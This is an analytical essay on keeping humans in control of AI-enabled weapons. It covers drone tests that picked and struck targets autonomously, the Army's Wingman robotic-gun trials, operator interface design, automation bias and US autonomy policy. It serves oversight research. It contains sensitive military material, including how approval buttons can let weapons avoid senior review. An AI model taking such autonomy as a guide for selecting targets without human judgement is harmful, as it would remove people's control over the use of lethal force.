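In January 2026, a drone flew over a test range in Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone belonged to a BAE Systems programme and ran software from Scaleout, a Swedish company. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene.

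Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* says the mission needed no communication. This is compatible with TechRadar's account if the link was there only for the pilot's use. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, which left the pilot up to two minutes to object after the search. If the pilot could have stopped the drone, it was a supervised autonomous weapon in the terms of the Pentagon's directive.

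A supervising pilot would have had to follow a changing list of targets. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), which may describe a separate flight, Scaleout explains that the software keeps updating its ranking and can react to a more important target without the operator. A pilot who checked the first choice and looked away could be supervising an attack on something else. The demonstration took place on a test range, and Tom's Hardware reported no combat use or purchase order. It showed that the software could find and attack a vehicle, but provided little evidence about whether a pilot could catch a bad choice.

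### The same equipment with or without a choice

| Case | Who finds the target | Who selects it | Last human input | Can a person stop it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with last-seconds guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Confirming the lock | Only while the link lasts |
| SkyFall interceptor | Software, then pilot | Pilot | Ordering the strike | Presumably only while the link lasts |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Software, near a station that people chose | Software, probably | Launch | No |
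| Swedish test | Software | Software | Pressing start | Yes, through the standby pilot |

The Hindustan Times points out that a drone with last-mile guidance and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They may differ only in a setting. Scaleout says that the same software modules can run at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that, around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces switched drones to a "Terminator mode" in which the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. If the report is true, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia were not the first of their kind. That may be why Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls them only the first that Russia is believed to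 have caused this way.

When software chooses the target on a drone with no link, most of the pilot's interface disappears. The pilot has no live picture, cannot mark a target, and gets no request to confirm the attack or chance to refuse it. The crew that launched the Zaporizhzhia drones worked with a destination and a route. They could not have seen people sheltering near the station on a screen, because the drones could not send back a picture. Such a crew needs to know before launch what the software will recognise as a target and what else near the destination might look like one. The Harpy poses a similar planning problem, but propane tanks stand in places where civilians live and work.

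People on the ground may be unable to tell which kind of drone is attacking. The missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia suggested to investigators that nobody could have confirmed the target, but an antenna on another drone would not prove that somebody had confirmed its target. To learn what the drones were meant to attack, the investigators had to read the software, which the Russians had left unencrypted. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt theirs to stop the enemy from copying it, according to CSIS.

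## Which interface designs help the operator?

Crews who have operated armed robotic vehicles have mostly asked for plain information, such as where the gun can point, whether the radio link will hold and whether the gun has jammed. Researchers have proposed more ambitious interfaces, which explain the software's reasoning or let an operator hand over a whole plan with one command. Few tests have used real weapons, so much of the evidence comes from studies of simulators, cars and, most recently, people who check AI's work at universities.

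| Design | What it shows or asks | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and mode display | Who is doing each task now | Mode confusion | Screen space; operators may stop noticing it |
| Transparency display | The machine's intentions, reasons and uncertainty | Blind trust, or distrust of good advice | Reading time |
| Playbook | Operator calls a named plan and adjusts it | Overload from many small commands | Operators may forget what a plan includes |
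| Early alert | A coming problem and what to do about it | Late takeover | Interruptions and false alarms |
| Check before confirming | Operator looks at the evidence, then approves | Approval by habit | Delay |

### One robotic gun, five people

The US Army's Wingman programme tested an interface of this kind with live ammunition. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a week of gunnery at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Five people in one Humvee operated a second, unmanned Humvee that carried a gun. Four soldiers and four marines, the first troops to operate the system, took turns as the crew, with an engineer driving the crewed vehicle.

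The commander authorised each engagement. A vehicle operator drove the robot with a gamepad, or marked waypoints on a map for it to follow. A scout used a long-range sensor on the crewed vehicle to find targets and measure the distance to them, and a gunner aimed the robot's gun and pulled the trigger.

Software was supposed to do part of the aiming by swinging the gun towards a target the scout had marked and then tracking it. According to DVIDS's *wingman first step toward weaponized robotics*, this would shorten engagements and overcome the delay of the radio link. Crews found the software very helpful in a simulator, but on the real vehicle it did not point accurately enough in elevation, so the engineers left it off and the gunners aimed by hand. The live firing therefore tested the displays and the crew's division of work, but not automated aiming.

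The commander, gunner and vehicle operator each had a touchscreen with a shared map and live video. The map showed the vehicles, planned routes and what each sensor could see. The video was marked with the camera's direction and elevation. Urgent alerts popped up at the top of the screen. The scout had no such screen, and sometimes had to climb back into the vehicle to ask for directions.

Each run consisted of seven engagements worth up to 100 points each. The crews averaged about 590 points out of 700 in eight runs without ammunition, and about 340 in four live-fire runs. In six of the live engagements they did not fire. Even excluding those six, they averaged 62 points per live engagement, compared with 84 without ammunition. The scores without ammunition may be too high, because the commander judged when the crews had hit a target. But the live runs were easier in one respect, because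 safety rules required the robot to stay parked while its gun was loaded.

Both crews improved between their two live runs, the soldiers from 306 points to 563 and the marines from 178 to 327. By the second run they had practised for two more days and some of the faults had changed, so the scores do not measure how much they had learned about the interface.

### Showing a mode, or removing it

Gunners kept reporting that their picture jumped. They normally disarmed the gun after every engagement. If they then pressed a switch on the grip to move it, the gun entered a "surveillance mode", which raised the barrel but left the camera where it was. Switching between armed and disarmed therefore moved both the gun and the camera. The developers had intended this behavior but had not considered that crews would disarm the gun so often.

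Schaefer and colleagues list 32 problems from the week and label 24 of them, including the picture jumps, as technical errors. Calling the jumps technical errors understates the role of interface design, because in surveillance mode the gun was doing what its designers intended. During one live run, the picture jumped three times while the gunner was pulling the trigger. The gun also fired too high in that run and the crew had to cease fire, though it is unclear whether surveillance mode was the cause.

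The developers disabled the mode on the vehicle rather than adding a label to the screen. A label could have shown gunners which mode they were in, but their picture would still have jumped. Removing a mode that nobody needs is often better than displaying it. But this mode presumably let a crew look at something without pointing the gun at it, and that ability would be worth keeping in a street full of civilians.

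Puscas reports a recommendation that, when a mode cannot be removed, the interface should show the mode and the automation's limits, and help the operator return to manual control. Her best evidence comes from cars. Researchers found that crashes happened when drivers thought a car was more automated than it was at that moment, particularly between partial and high automation. They called the range between the two an "unsafe valley", but did not conclude that high automation was unsafe in itself.

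A display of who is doing what should also show how one person's task limits another's. In one Wingman run, the commander sent the robot to a spot where the gunner could not turn the gun far enough left, and the crew had to repeat the engagement. The map could show the areas covered by the gun and sensors, but a bug made them appear too large and too dark. Crews asked for accurate coverage areas and a way to hide them when they obscured the map.

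### Intentions, reasons and uncertainty

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of "agent transparency", which describes what a machine should show the people working with it. Its three levels match the three parts of situation awareness. At the first level, the display shows what the machine is doing and trying to achieve. The second level adds its reasons, and the third adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

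Suppose a robotic vehicle stops on a hillside. A first-level display shows that it has stopped and that its destination is still the ridge. A second-level display adds that the slope ahead may be too steep. A third-level display also shows that a detour would take four minutes and that the slope estimate is poor. The operator can then check the slope through the camera instead of wondering whether the vehicle has broken down.

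The model gives designers a sensible list of what to include, but it doesn't establish how much an operator can read before having to act. Puscas cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they took over from it. But operators may not use every cue that designers add to the screen. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment in which pilots under time pressure made airline-style cockpit decisions faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the cues they had.

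Puscas gives several reasons why explanations can make the operator's work harder. In intense combat, reading one adds to the workload. An explanation can overwhelm people with detail or reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works. It can also persuade an operator who ought to be checking further, and two operators may interpret it differently. Many existing explanation tools make sense mainly to experts in machine learning.

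She criticises labels like the "hostile, 87%" in the earlier example because the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% means, and may react differently if the screen shows "13% uncertainty" instead.

The number can also mislead someone who knows how accurate the software is. If 100 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and the software classifies 87% of hostile and non-hostile objects alike correctly, it will mark 87 hostile objects and 117 non-hostile ones as hostile. Only 43% of the objects it marks as hostile actually are. A display that showed the operator the 87% when they needed the 43% would encourage them to shoot.

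Operators can get some information about the software after an engagement. Puscas distinguishes transparency during an action from an explanation afterwards. In a debriefing, a crew has time to study why the software acted as it did, and can use what they learn about its weaknesses on the next mission. During the engagement, they might need only a warning that the software handles this kind of situation badly.

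The Wingman crews reported no information overload and asked for more information. This is consistent with Puscas, because they wanted additions such as contour lines, a map scale and an alert when the gun malfunctioned, which take much less time to absorb than an explanation of how software classified a target. Most of the targeting software was also switched off, so there was little reasoning to explain.

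### Calling a play

With a "playbook" interface, the operator picks a named plan, much as a sports coach calls a play, and the software fills in the details. The operator can change any part of the plan. A plan called "Watch the crossroads" might include a route, a viewing position, a sector to scan and the conditions for an alert. An operator who distrusted the route could take over the driving and leave the scanning to the software. This avoids the problem described earlier, in which a weapon with only two modes makes the operator take back several tasks at once.

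The Wingman crews asked for something similar on a small scale. They wanted to program a main route and alternatives and switch between them, and to set a path for the gun to sweep while firing. The software could save routes to a file but did not make them easy to access on the screen. Waypoints also appeared in the wrong place on the real system, and one operator had trouble starting a route. An operator can't delegate much driving until these basic functions work.

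A study by Stubbs and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues review, tested a related idea with simulated exploration robots. A software assistant helped people plan, and it supervised the less capable robots for them. People with the assistant explored more efficiently than people without it, and had a more accurate idea of what the robots could do. The experiment supports delegating through a layer of planning, but the assistant was not a playbook and the robots were not armed.

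Delegation moves some of the work earlier. Chen and colleagues explain that more complex tasks need more planning and instruction, and that the quality of this preparation affects how much people have to monitor and intervene later. A playbook therefore suits a team with recurring tasks and time to prepare, and is less useful in situations no play covers.

In a weapon, the designer also has to decide which actions a play may include. If "hold the crossroads" includes permission to fire at vehicles that appear there, the operator delegates target selection with one command, perhaps without remembering it. A semiautonomous weapon could still use plays for navigation and positioning while the operator decides on each target separately.

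### Alerts that leave time to act

When Wingman's radio link failed, the screen showed that communications were down but not what the crew should do. The crews said that losing the link damaged their trust in the robot. The developers planned a message instructing crews to wait until the system reconnected, which would at least stop them from trying remedies that could not work.

An earlier warning would be more useful. The crews asked for the map to show how far the link would reach, roughly a kilometre. If the robot is driving at 20 kilometres an hour and the warning comes 100 metres before the limit, the operator has 18 seconds to stop or turn round. The limit also varies with terrain. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) reports that soldiers in a later trial controlled robots up to two kilometres away but struggled to do so in dense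 forest. A map circle drawn for open ground would encourage operators to drive too far into the trees.

Wingman crews singled out one early alert as helpful. The ammunition count changed colour when ammunition was low, which gave them time to plan without interrupting them. A pop-up over the video would have been harder to miss, but might have hidden a target.

Alerts cannot fully solve the problem of an operator who has had nothing to do for hours. One expert told Puscas that it is difficult to make sense of a sudden event after a quiet period, "no matter how good the interface is". To keep operators engaged, designers have suggested prompting them to check the system's status or asking them to search for particular objects. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley told Puscas that the real answer was to give operators meaningful tasks.

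In Wingman, the vehicle operator often had too little to do, while the commander had to go through several menus to mark each target as friendly or hostile. Wingman's developers could have helped both by giving some of that work to someone else. The crews suggested the scout, who had already seen the target. Chen and colleagues illustrate text lists of recent events, which can show operators what changed while they were busy elsewhere. But somebody still has to read the list before acting, and one comment from the Wingman crews was that most firefights end within ten seconds.

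### Making the operator check

In Wingman, the commander authorised the engagement and the gunner pulled the trigger. Both could use the video to identify the target, so either could notice a mistake, but the same blurred picture might mislead them both. Two people are most useful as a check if they have evidence from different sources, such as the scout's sensor and the gun's camera.

A physical step can also prevent an accidental shot. Wingman's arming switch required the gunner to use both hands or take one off the joystick. Gunners complained that this slowed them down, particularly because they armed and disarmed so often. The switch delayed good and bad decisions equally, and it did not make the gunner look at the target again.

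To make the operator check the picture before an attack, an interface would have to display a question whose answer could change the decision, such as "Is anyone beside the vehicle?" A prompt like "Confirm attack?" can be answered by pressing a button without looking. The question would have to vary with the software's known weaknesses, or operators would soon answer it by habit. This design idea is reasonable, but it needs testing with people who are tired and under threat.

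Chen and colleagues report an experiment by Manzey and colleagues that shows why such a step may be needed. Participants worked on several tasks at once in a simulated control job while software diagnosed faults for them. The software usually helped, but when its diagnosis was wrong, about half the participants followed it.

Checking every output does not necessarily make oversight effective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in computer science and psychology to oversee software that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that took account of the software's strengths and weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases.

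A weapon's operator cannot check only a sample of its targets, because a mistaken killing cannot be undone. But an operator who knows which mistakes the machine tends to make could use that knowledge to decide what to examine first. A Patriot crew who knew that the computer tended to mistake descending aircraft for missiles would have had a reason to check the flight path first.

Small design choices also affect whether an operator checks the right item. Wingman's list of threats reordered itself during engagements, and the commanders asked for a constant order. If the list changes after an operator reads a line and looks away, they can select the wrong threat. The software already offered other ways to sort the list, so part of the solution was making them easier to find.

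### What the army found next

In 2020 the army ran a larger trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four armed robots, each with its own operator and gunner. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that three of the four robot crews scored at least 600 out of 700 points in live-fire gunnery. The least experienced crew scored 299, mainly because they were slow to identify and engage targets.

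These scores are much better than Wingman's but weak evidence for shared control, because the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually. They were slow to adopt the automated functions even after substantial training. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. The vehicles had technical problems, and safety limits kept them slow when they drove themselves. An operator might therefore have understood the automation well and still preferred to drive manually.

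Low trust is a problem only if the machine is more reliable than its crew believes. A display that persuaded these soldiers to rely on an unreliable vehicle would have made things worse. The gunners' low rating of the vehicles' autonomy is more worrying, because they had not used the self-driving function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, crew members can adopt each other's opinions of a machine without having used it themselves, and too much trust could spread in the same way.

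The map worked well. Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who ran the army's programme, said in AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* that it "absolutely blew us away", because soldiers could see where they and the robots were and exchange graphics. He had an interest in the programme's success, but he also acknowledged that the remote crews could not feel a vehicle sink into sand or begin to tip, as somebody driving a Humvee can. They also wanted to see down steep slopes and hear the sounds around the robot. At an observation post, they might not know that their own robot was making enough noise to give itself away.

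More video also gave operators more work. Wingman gunners had asked for a wide view to scan their surroundings, and the Fort Carson vehicles had cameras covering all 360 degrees. Sergeant Scott Conklin, who operated one, told Lacdan that a two-person crew could handle the extra workload but that the frenetic pace of working with the cameras was challenging. An army official quoted by Defense Daily said the trial had shown that soldiers could move the robots, shoot and communicate, but not how long they could do so before they "get burned out staring at a screen".

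The army later put the Wingman display, the Warfighter Machine Interface, on control units for soldiers on foot (U.S. Army, *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning*). But it cancelled the competition for the robotic vehicles in spring 2025 (Minadeo, 2025, *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year*). By August it had turned to commercial vehicles costing no more than $650,000 each (IDGA, *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*). A new vehicle may bring new controls, so some of what soldiers taught the developers could be lost.

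### How many vehicles can one person run?

There were five people for one robot in Wingman and 12 people for four robots at Fort Carson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, the Army hoped that better navigation and AI might eventually let one operator control several robots.

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise vary with the task. Chen and colleagues compare the missile experiments described earlier, in which performance dropped at 16 missiles, with research on air traffic controllers, who could manage about 17 aircraft well. Others have put the limit for drones lower. The missiles steered themselves and the airliners had pilots, and one person can supervise fewer vehicles when each needs more manual control.

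Handling even one ground robot can be too much for an operator who has another job. In an experiment by Chen and Joyner, people searched for targets and fired at them while looking after a robot and answering messages. They performed worse when they had several complex tasks at once. When the robot could do more by itself, they could concentrate on the harder work and intervene only when necessary.

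The more time an interface takes to read, the fewer vehicles one operator can handle. If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes, one operator can serve at most six, with no time for anything else. Adding an explanation that takes ten seconds to read each time lowers the maximum to four. The real limit is lower in both cases, because two vehicles may need help at the same moment. With armed vehicles, the designer has to plan for simultaneous demands rather than the average, since an attack can endanger all the vehicles at once.

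### What operators have to learn

Training and interface design depend on each other. Puscas warns that operators tend to carry habits from an older interface to a new one. Wingman's gunners had this problem within a week. The real control grip was not available for the simulator, so they first practised on a gamepad with different buttons and sensitivity.

She also argues that operators need to know where a system is most vulnerable, which engineers do not always explain well. Two of the eight Wingman participants asked for practice that was less scripted, because repeating one scenario can build too much confidence. Crews also wanted to rehearse failures such as a lost link. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have benefited from the same kind of practice.

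Software that continues to learn makes training harder to keep up to date. It may learn different things in the field than it did in training, so an operator's understanding of it can become wrong. Operators would then need refresher courses tied to changes in the software. Matthew Johnson, who led the work on coactive design, told Puscas that people and machines should train together, as surgical teams do. That would help a crew learn how the machine behaves, but it cannot remove the limits on vigilance described earlier, which vary from person to person.

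### Does the operator's work make a difference?

Operators also need to learn whether their decisions were right. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

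After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their reviews. They also used the tutors' past comments to change the assistant's instructions. The filter made the work more stimulating and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but they remained unsure whether their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for a missing connection between overseers' actions and outcomes.

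The study had no comparison group, and it measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. The tutors also had days to review a conversation, while a weapon's operator may have seconds. But some weapon operators also don't find out the results of their decisions, like the drone pilots who never learn what they hit. An air-defence operator who holds fire may never hear whose aircraft it was. A better screen could show this only if somebody investigated the result and reported it to the crew.

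## What do the rules require, and is a button press enough?

American rules require an interface that a trained operator can understand, but they do not require the operator to examine the target before approving an attack. A weapon still counts as semiautonomous if its operator approves every recommendation without thinking. That classification does not establish that the operator controls the weapon, and the US government has told other countries that such an operator exercises little judgement.

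### Three demands on the interface

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets three requirements for the interfaces of autonomous and semiautonomous weapons. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions they need to perform and which the weapon will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

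These are sensible responses to the failures described earlier. Better status feedback might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the tactical director would have seen that the batteries were in automatic mode before ordering the launchers to ready. But the directive doesn't specify how quickly an operator must be able to read the display, or how many mode errors are too many, so a developer could argue that a small label reading "semi-automatic" is transparent feedback.

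The rules refer to trained operators, so part of the burden falls on training rather than on the interface. The services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do, and must periodically check that operators and commanders understand its limits, including what an enemy might do to it. Patriot crews had also completed their training, so the value of certification depends on the quality of the training.

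Another rule requires a weapon to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else to stop or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get further input, so it would have to break off if it strayed for too long. American testers applying this rule to the Ukrainian trial, where a drone wandered for 20 minutes before finding its car, would have had to decide whether that was too long.

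The directive comes closest to addressing handovers in its rules on testing. If developers change a weapon's "state transition matrix", which describes how it can pass from one operating state to another, the whole weapon may have to go through operational testing again. That makes sense because a new mode can create several new ways for a task to pass between operator and machine, as the count of 160 possible handovers suggested. However, the Pentagon's director of operational testing decides whether to require the new test, and the Arms Control Association reports that the department's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

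### The review that semiautonomous weapons skip

Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the second review, they verify that tests have shown that the interface, training and procedures allow appropriate human judgement. They also check that the weapon meets the three interface requirements.

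A weapon needs neither review if its users don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode, but officials must document why it is exempt. It still has to meet the interface requirements, which are checked through the ordinary procurement system.

Some supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks and select only equipment, not people, as targets. A new ship-defence gun like the Phalanx or a new Patriot used against missiles would probably qualify. The type of weapon behind the two friendly-fire accidents of 2003 could therefore reach its crews without a senior check of its interface.

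The case for the exemptions is reasonable. Three senior officials can't study every guided missile, and having a person select each target removes one large source of risk. But if dividing tasks between operator and machine makes an interface harder to design, the exemptions put some of the hardest interfaces through the less demanding procedure.

The exemption may also give developers an incentive to label a weapon semiautonomous. Suppose a company has a drone whose software can find and attack vehicles on its own. The drone needs two senior approvals if the military intends to use that ability, but neither if the company adds an approval button and the military promises always to use it. The button could be a real safeguard or an easy way around the review, and the exemption itself doesn't distinguish between the two. This is an inference from the rules, and there is no public evidence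 that a company has added a button for this reason. The incentive also has a benefit, because it rewards developers for leaving target selection to a person.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the interface requirements. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the fiscal 2026 defence act's notable provisions.

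Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive would help officials who work on robotic weapons, because its flowchart and new advisory group made the approval process clearer without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Both assessments could be right, since the directive mainly tells officials how to get a weapon approved.

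### Semiautonomous by doctrine

Just Security points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semiautonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Altius drone may be one of them, since its maker has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", although a person reportedly approves each engagement.

A restriction of this kind can work. Militaries depend on people not doing everything their equipment allows, and the directive forbids commanders from using or modifying a semiautonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval. But a rule is easier to change than a machine, particularly when a unit is losing drones to jamming and the operator's approval step keeps failing.

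Such a restriction is also hard for outsiders to verify. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. Knowing the drone's capabilities cannot settle the dispute, which is about how its users had set it for those attacks.

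What the interface needs to show depends on whether the restriction is technical or doctrinal. If the weapon is technically unable to attack without approval, the operator only needs to know how to approve an attack. If only doctrine prevents it, the operator also needs to know whether the restriction is switched on and who can switch it off. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of weapons with both semiautonomous and autonomous modes, unless their autonomous use is exempt. However, it treats a mode as autonomous only if somebody intends to use it that way, so an autonomous capability that the software has but nobody plans to use might escape review.

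### A rewrite that has not appeared

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 text by 3 September. It does not appear to have been published yet, so its changes are unknown and the 2023 text is still the best guide to current policy.

The lack of a published text is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, and the change became known only when Bloomberg reporters saw the document. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes a current practice in which a human starts each action and a future one with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, despite serious moral and legal dilemmas.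 If the military follows this course, more operators will have the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

Officials describe the current rules in stronger terms than the rules use. One told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". It also defines weapons that select and attack targets with no further action by an operator, and sets out how to approve them. It requires every weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by saying that the right level depends on the circumstances.

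Congress may set more specific rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI to let operators supervise and stop them, give the people in control adequate data, include a fail-safe for manual control, and record how they selected targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses, which would help anyone trying to find out which interfaces cause mistakes. A separate provision would have the Pentagon study how AI affects its users' skills.

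The directive requires that a weapon *allow* people to exercise judgement, while the committee would have the department *ensure* that they exercise it. The difference is important because a screen with a good picture and an approve button might meet the first standard, but to meet the second, somebody would have to find out whether operators look at the picture.

The bill has not become law. The House passed a version that leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities will start again.

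Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should legally require humans to make decisions about force. A reliable weapon can still be used without human judgement, since users have less reason to wait for a person when the weapon works very well.

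### How ten projects followed the guidelines

Written rules do not show what developers do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors compared the projects with the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, which are separate from the directive and cover areas such as governance, testing and trust.

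KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

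The first number is not necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks ought to find some. The four that reported none may deserve more attention than the six that did. The second number is harder to interpret. Some projects were at an early stage, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that in four projects *no* requirement matched the tenets. The third number matters most for operators, because software can perform worse when the enemy or the weather changes, and the crew may be the last to find out.

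The answers date from the summer of 2025, and, as the auditors caution, ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The tenets are guidance in a memo, not binding instructions. The published answers don't show whether operators could understand their screens, so they are only indirect evidence about interfaces.

The tenets do bear on the directive in one way, because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for carrying them out. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 pieces of work were unfinished in April 2026. The office that supports the work had filled three of its ten posts. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach troops about AI, including when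 they should not simply accept a machine's judgement. The shortage may also leave developers with few people to ask for help in designing against automation bias.

### What an approval has to include

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, tried to define acceptable human control in *Staying in the loop* (2016). He reduced Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to five that apply to attacks. The table adds examples from earlier sections and the American category for each level.

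| Sharkey's level | Example | American category | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack | Droid on the foggy road | Semiautonomous | Acceptable, under conditions |
| 2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Screen that marks three vehicles | Semiautonomous | Acceptable if the person deliberates |
| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve | Patriot, semiautomatic mode | Semiautonomous | Unacceptable |
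| 4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Patriot, automatic mode | Supervised autonomous | Unacceptable |
| 5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | Harpy | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

The Pentagon draws its line between levels 3 and 4, and Sharkey draws his between 2 and 3, so they disagree only about level 3, the button press. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias. People who receive a single answer tend to look for reasons to believe it, and under time pressure they rely on quick, automatic thinking that suppresses doubt.

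His conditions for level 1 are more useful to a designer than the level number. The operator must know the situation around the target at the time of the attack and be able to react to changes. They must think actively about the decision, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and who else might be hurt. They must also have a quick way to call off the attack.

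Some weapons at level 1 would fail these conditions. The pilot of an attack drone selects the target personally, but may have only a blurred picture and may lose the link before the drone arrives. Level 2 weapons can fail them too. The students who received a ranked list of missiles followed bad rankings, even though they were free to choose differently.

Sharkey's verdict on level 3 is harsher than the evidence supports. The West Point cadets switched to fewer than one in ten of the AI's wrong recommendations, which is worrying in a weapon but far from blind obedience. It is also hard to see how a ship's crew could defend themselves at level 1 against a missile ten seconds away. Sharkey's conditions seem right for attacks on people and vehicles, where the operator usually has time to examine the target. For missile defence, they serve as a list of what the crew gives up in order to respond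 in time.

### Meaningful control, judgement or command

Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from two ideas they expected most people to share. The first was that a machine should not use force with no human control at all. The second was that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any real sense. They argued that control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a timely chance to act and someone who is accountable afterwards.

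The phrase "meaningful human control" is appealing because it covers what the operator knows and can do, while the loop labels indicate only whether an operator is present. But nobody can measure "meaningful", so a government can set the standard high or low depending on whether it wants to ban a weapon or sell it.

American officials have preferred the term "judgement" to "control". In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, they argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve strikes by reflex, with little or no judgement about the use of force. This is close to Roff and Moyes's second idea, although they are on the opposite side of the argument, so both sides agree that a reflexive button press is inadequate. Yet under the Pentagon's categories, a weapon whose operator approves by reflex is still semiautonomous and remains exempt from senior review.

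Just Security wrote in July 2026 that a decade of expert meetings had not achieved their main goals, partly because governments disagree about definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. A draft the experts discussed in 2025 combined the rival terms by calling for human judgement and control suited to the context. It concerned weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so a weapon with an approval button could fall outside it even if the operator understood very little.

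A third proposal is to speak of command. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt addresses attacks that happen too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. She compares these situations to medical care for patients who can no longer speak for themselves but may have written down in advance which treatments they accept. Commanders could likewise deliberate before a mission and record what a weapon may do in which circumstances. Devitt calls this record an "advance control directive".

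This concept describes some existing practice better than "control" does. The crew of a Phalanx decide when to switch it on and which speeds count as threatening, and those decisions matter more than anything they can do in the last five seconds. The concept also moves the interface problem to the planning stage, when people have time to read.

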